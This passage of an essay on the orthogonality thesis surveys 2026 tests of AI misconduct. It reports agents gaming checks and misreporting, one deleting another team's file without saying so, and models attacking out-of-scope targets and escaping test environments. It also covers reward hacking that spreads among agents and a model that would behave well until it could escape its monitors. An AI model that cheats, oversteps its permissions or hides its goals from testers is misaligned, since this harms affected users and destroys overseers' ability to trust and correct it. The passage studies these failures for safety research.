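Models often seem not to work through the consequences of their actions at all. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gave twelve models dilemmas about self-preservation, scarce resources or preserving a goal, then changed what the actions would lead to. By the paper's measure, the models stuck to the same action about 32 per cent of the time on average, and 29.5 per cent of the time in the dilemmas about goals. In those dilemmas, the rate was 72.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and 49.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 did relatively well.

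A model that chose actions by their results would choose differently when the results changed. If a model keeps choosing the same action anyway, it may have learned that this type of action is the approved answer to this type of question. Such a model is less like the single-minded planner of the thought experiment, but hardly safer. Its operators may see it accept correction in a hundred familiar dilemmas and still learn little about what it would do in a dilemma where the same words had different consequences.

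### Ability and cheating

Models of similar ability don't behave alike, so ability alone doesn't settle how a system behaves. Gray Swan, a testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

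| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are rough estimates. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent. Uncertainty of that size could easily change the order near the top, but it wouldn't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

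Some of the tracker's most capable models are among those that cheat least, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5. Greater intelligence might have improved their conduct. But a developer that releases a better model has usually also had more time to train it not to cheat, and the tracker can't separate the effects of ability and training.

Another test of OpenAI models had the opposite result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one in the table, simulated security tests before its release, with its built-in blocks on such activity switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A newer model can therefore do worse than its predecessors on one kind of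 misconduct even if its developer does well on another. There may be no single quantity, such as "honesty", that rises or falls as models improve.

AISI has also measured unprompted attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests. It uses another language model to review the tested model's full reasoning and actions. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

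These systems can state a rule while in a situation where it applies to them, and still break it. This bears on the argument that a superintelligence would know what is right and therefore do it. A strong internalist can answer, as with the amoral professor, that the systems weren't making sincere judgements. That may be true, but the owner of a computer they attack is harmed either way.

Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents left their test environment to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Escape was a means to that score, and nothing in the episode suggests that being outside was a final goal.

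### The same model in different company

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a model's conduct can change while the model stays the same, so the comparison between models need not mean that each one has a fixed character, good or bad. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, Vaid put agents into teams whose members could see one another's work. Agents cheated by passing an automated check without properly doing the task.

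When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to look at, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

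When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. An agent that wanted only acceptance would have less reason to copy a cheat that had failed than one that had worked, so imitation explains this better than a desire for acceptance does. The finding supports Byrnes's view that present language models owe much of their behaviour to copying, but it also means that an imitator can pick up bad conduct from whatever is around it.

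The experiment mostly supports the orthogonality thesis. The agents had the same abilities in each condition, and a line or two of text was enough to change how they used them. The results fit less well with the idea that each machine has one final goal that explains all its behaviour, because these agents behaved more like people whose standards depend on their colleagues.

Teaching a model one bad habit, or training it narrowly in some other way, can also change its conduct much more broadly, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This casts doubt on the idea that a developer can adjust one goal without changing anything else. A model's dispositions seem to change together, as one would expect if training selects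 among humanlike personas.

That makes a system that wants only to escape harder to produce by present methods. If a company rewarded a model only for breaking out of sealed computers, the model might also become more willing to lie or to sabotage its monitors. Such a model would have other goals besides escape, and so would be more dangerous after escaping than the machine in the thought experiment. This doesn't refute Armstrong's claim that a machine with only that goal could exist. It does count against the strong form of the thesis, at least for builders limited to present methods, because some combinations of motives are harder for them to produce than others.

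### What tests of present models can't settle

Researchers can show that a pairing of ability and motive is possible by producing an example, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the pairing is impossible. If no capable model has ever cared only about its own location, the most likely reason is that nobody has tried to train one, since companies want models that do useful work. An example among present models also couldn't prove that the same pairing is possible in a superintelligence, which is where Armstrong thought the thesis was most vulnerable.

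Thorstad similarly objects that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the argument for catastrophe needs, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. In one, a program that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful cut them down as fast as it could in new surroundings, and destroyed the forest. He is right about the cases, but no system so far has been able to disempower humanity, so none could have shown whether one would do so if it could. Experiments might still find the relevant motive in a weak system, such as a model that gave up all its tasks in order to stay outside.

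Trends are also hard to extend. Hägele and colleagues found that as models get larger, their failures become more coherent on easy questions and perhaps less coherent on hard ones. A question that is hard for a 2025 model may be easy for a superintelligence, so whether a superintelligence's failures would be coherent depends on which tasks it still found difficult. Planning an escape from a human laboratory might not be one of them. A superintelligence might also have a quite different design from a language model, as Byrnes expects, and then even a trend that held for all language models might not apply to it.

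According to The Decoder, AISI warns that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because better models may find ways of cheating that are more damaging and harder to detect. A model that cheats by skipping a test in 1 per cent of runs is a nuisance, but a superintelligence that tried to take over its own monitors at the same rate would need to succeed only once.

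It can also be unclear what situation a model believed it was in. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an incident at AISI in which researchers weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. A model may break rules because it thinks it is in a game, or behave well because it suspects a test, so its behavior may not show whether it would be harmless elsewhere.

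Tests of behaviour reveal less about a machine's goals as the machine gets better at hiding them. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine secretly wants to escape, and that a machine with this wish would give itself away in 1 per cent of tests. It would get through 100 tests without a slip about 37 per cent of the time, so if a machine does get through them all, the chance that it secretly wants to escape falls to about 4 per cent. Present models slip often enough for such tests to be useful. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would have good reason to behave well until it could leave, and might be able enough never to slip. In that case, the chance would still be 10 per cent after a million tests.
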